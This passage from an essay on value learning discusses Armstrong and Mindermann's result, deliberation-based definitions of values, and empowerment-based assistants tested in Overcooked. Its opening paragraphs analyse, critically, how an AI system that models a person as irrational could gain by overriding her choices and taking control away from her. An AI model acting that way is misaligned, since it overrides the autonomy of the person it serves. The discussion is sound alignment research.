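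The system doesn't need such a gamble if it models her as irrational. Suppose her mistakes leave her earning only 80 by herself, while forcing her to pursue her own values perfectly would earn 100. The system would then gain by forcing her even if it were completely certain of those values. Other researchers had argued that a robot should sometimes disobey an irrational person for her own good. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument, because the robot that best served her preferences would take control away from her.

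The conclusion depends on leaving out mental integrity and self-determination, which they note their formalism doesn't yet capture. If moving the person from A to B without her consent counts as a harm of 0.2, the required credence in "mistake" rises from 67% to 80%. If the harm is 0.5 or more, no credence is high enough. But somebody has to decide how much her control over her own life is worth, and they can't work that out from the choices that started the dispute.

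Guarding against the worst case gives a person some protection from being wrongly overridden. If a system keeps the reading in which her actions match exactly what she wants, it treats overriding her as something that could be a serious loss. But that reading also discourages the system from correcting any of her mistakes. Keeping several readings therefore still depends on psychological assumptions, which enter through the list of readings, their probabilities and the scale on which the analyst compares them.

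### Letting deliberation define her values

Christiano's preferred alternative is deliberation. A person's complete policy includes what she would conclude after a month of thinking about A and B, with good information and someone to answer her questions. An analyst can treat that conclusion as the definition of what she values, without deciding which of her earlier choices were mistakes.

He still has to design the deliberation, including what she learns first, who advises her, and when she has thought for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Bernheim and Rangel's argument about choices between choices applies too, since a conclusion reached through deliberation is also a choice made at a distance. If she resembles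 SuperReasoner, she may deliberate perfectly and still reach no conclusion.

So the analyst now has to assume which conditions improve her judgement, rather than how she makes ordinary decisions. This seems better to me because she can help choose the conditions and object to them, and it is somewhat reassuring if two different procedures reach the same conclusion. However, the analyst can't observe the result of a deliberation that never takes place, so if a system predicts what she would have concluded, that prediction also needs checking.

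A more modest approach is to infer values only in narrow domains, such as Christiano's example of driving to a destination. The calculation with higher stakes suggests checking, in such domains, whether the options differ by more than any plausible bias. If B is better by 5 and the strongest plausible pull is 1.5, the assistant can recommend B without settling whether the pull is a mistake. This check requires psychological knowledge, but only enough to put an upper limit on the size of the biases, which is easier to obtain than a complete planner.

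### Helping without inferring rewards

Some researchers have built assistants that don't estimate what a person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed increasing her *empowerment*, her ability to control what happens around her. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops this into a method for more complicated environments. It measures how much her current action $a$ reveals about a later state $s^+$, given her present state $s$:

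$$I(a;s^+\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a)}{P(s^+\mid s)}\right]$$

Suppose a visitor is equally likely to walk through any of four doors, each leading to a different room. Her action carries 2 bits of information about where she will be. If a blocked corridor makes two of the doors lead to the same room, her action carries 1.5 bits. An assistant that maximises this information clears the corridor without needing to know which room she wants.

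The method was tested in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human cook trained by imitation. Higher scores are better:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the cook's rewards | Acting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In two of the kitchens, inferring rewards was hardly better than acting at random, and in the third it was much worse. Empowerment did best in all three. This is encouraging for tasks where a helper mainly needs to stay out of the way, but the experiments involved no real people.

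The method uses no planner, so a wrong planner can't mislead it. The psychology returns in the argument that empowerment is good for her. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is her empowerment added up over time, with later steps counting for less, and $\mathcal{J}$ is the average reward she achieves. More empowerment therefore guarantees her a higher minimum. But the proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, that every state is reachable, and that her possible reward functions are spread evenly, so that no goal is more likely than another. A directional pull towards defaults violates the first assumption.

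Having more options can also conflict with what a person wants. The paper gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. They will have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them. In the default example, where her action determines which option she gets, her choice carries 0.84 bits when A is the default, 0.53 bits when B is, and 0.96 bits when neither is. The choice of someone who always picks B because she is sure about it carries zero bits, however free she is to choose otherwise.

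An assistant guided by this measure would therefore cancel the default and make her choose without one. If the default had been misleading her, this would help. If she really likes keeping what she has, she would lose that benefit, and even if she then chose B, she would be 1.0 worse off than if she had kept A.
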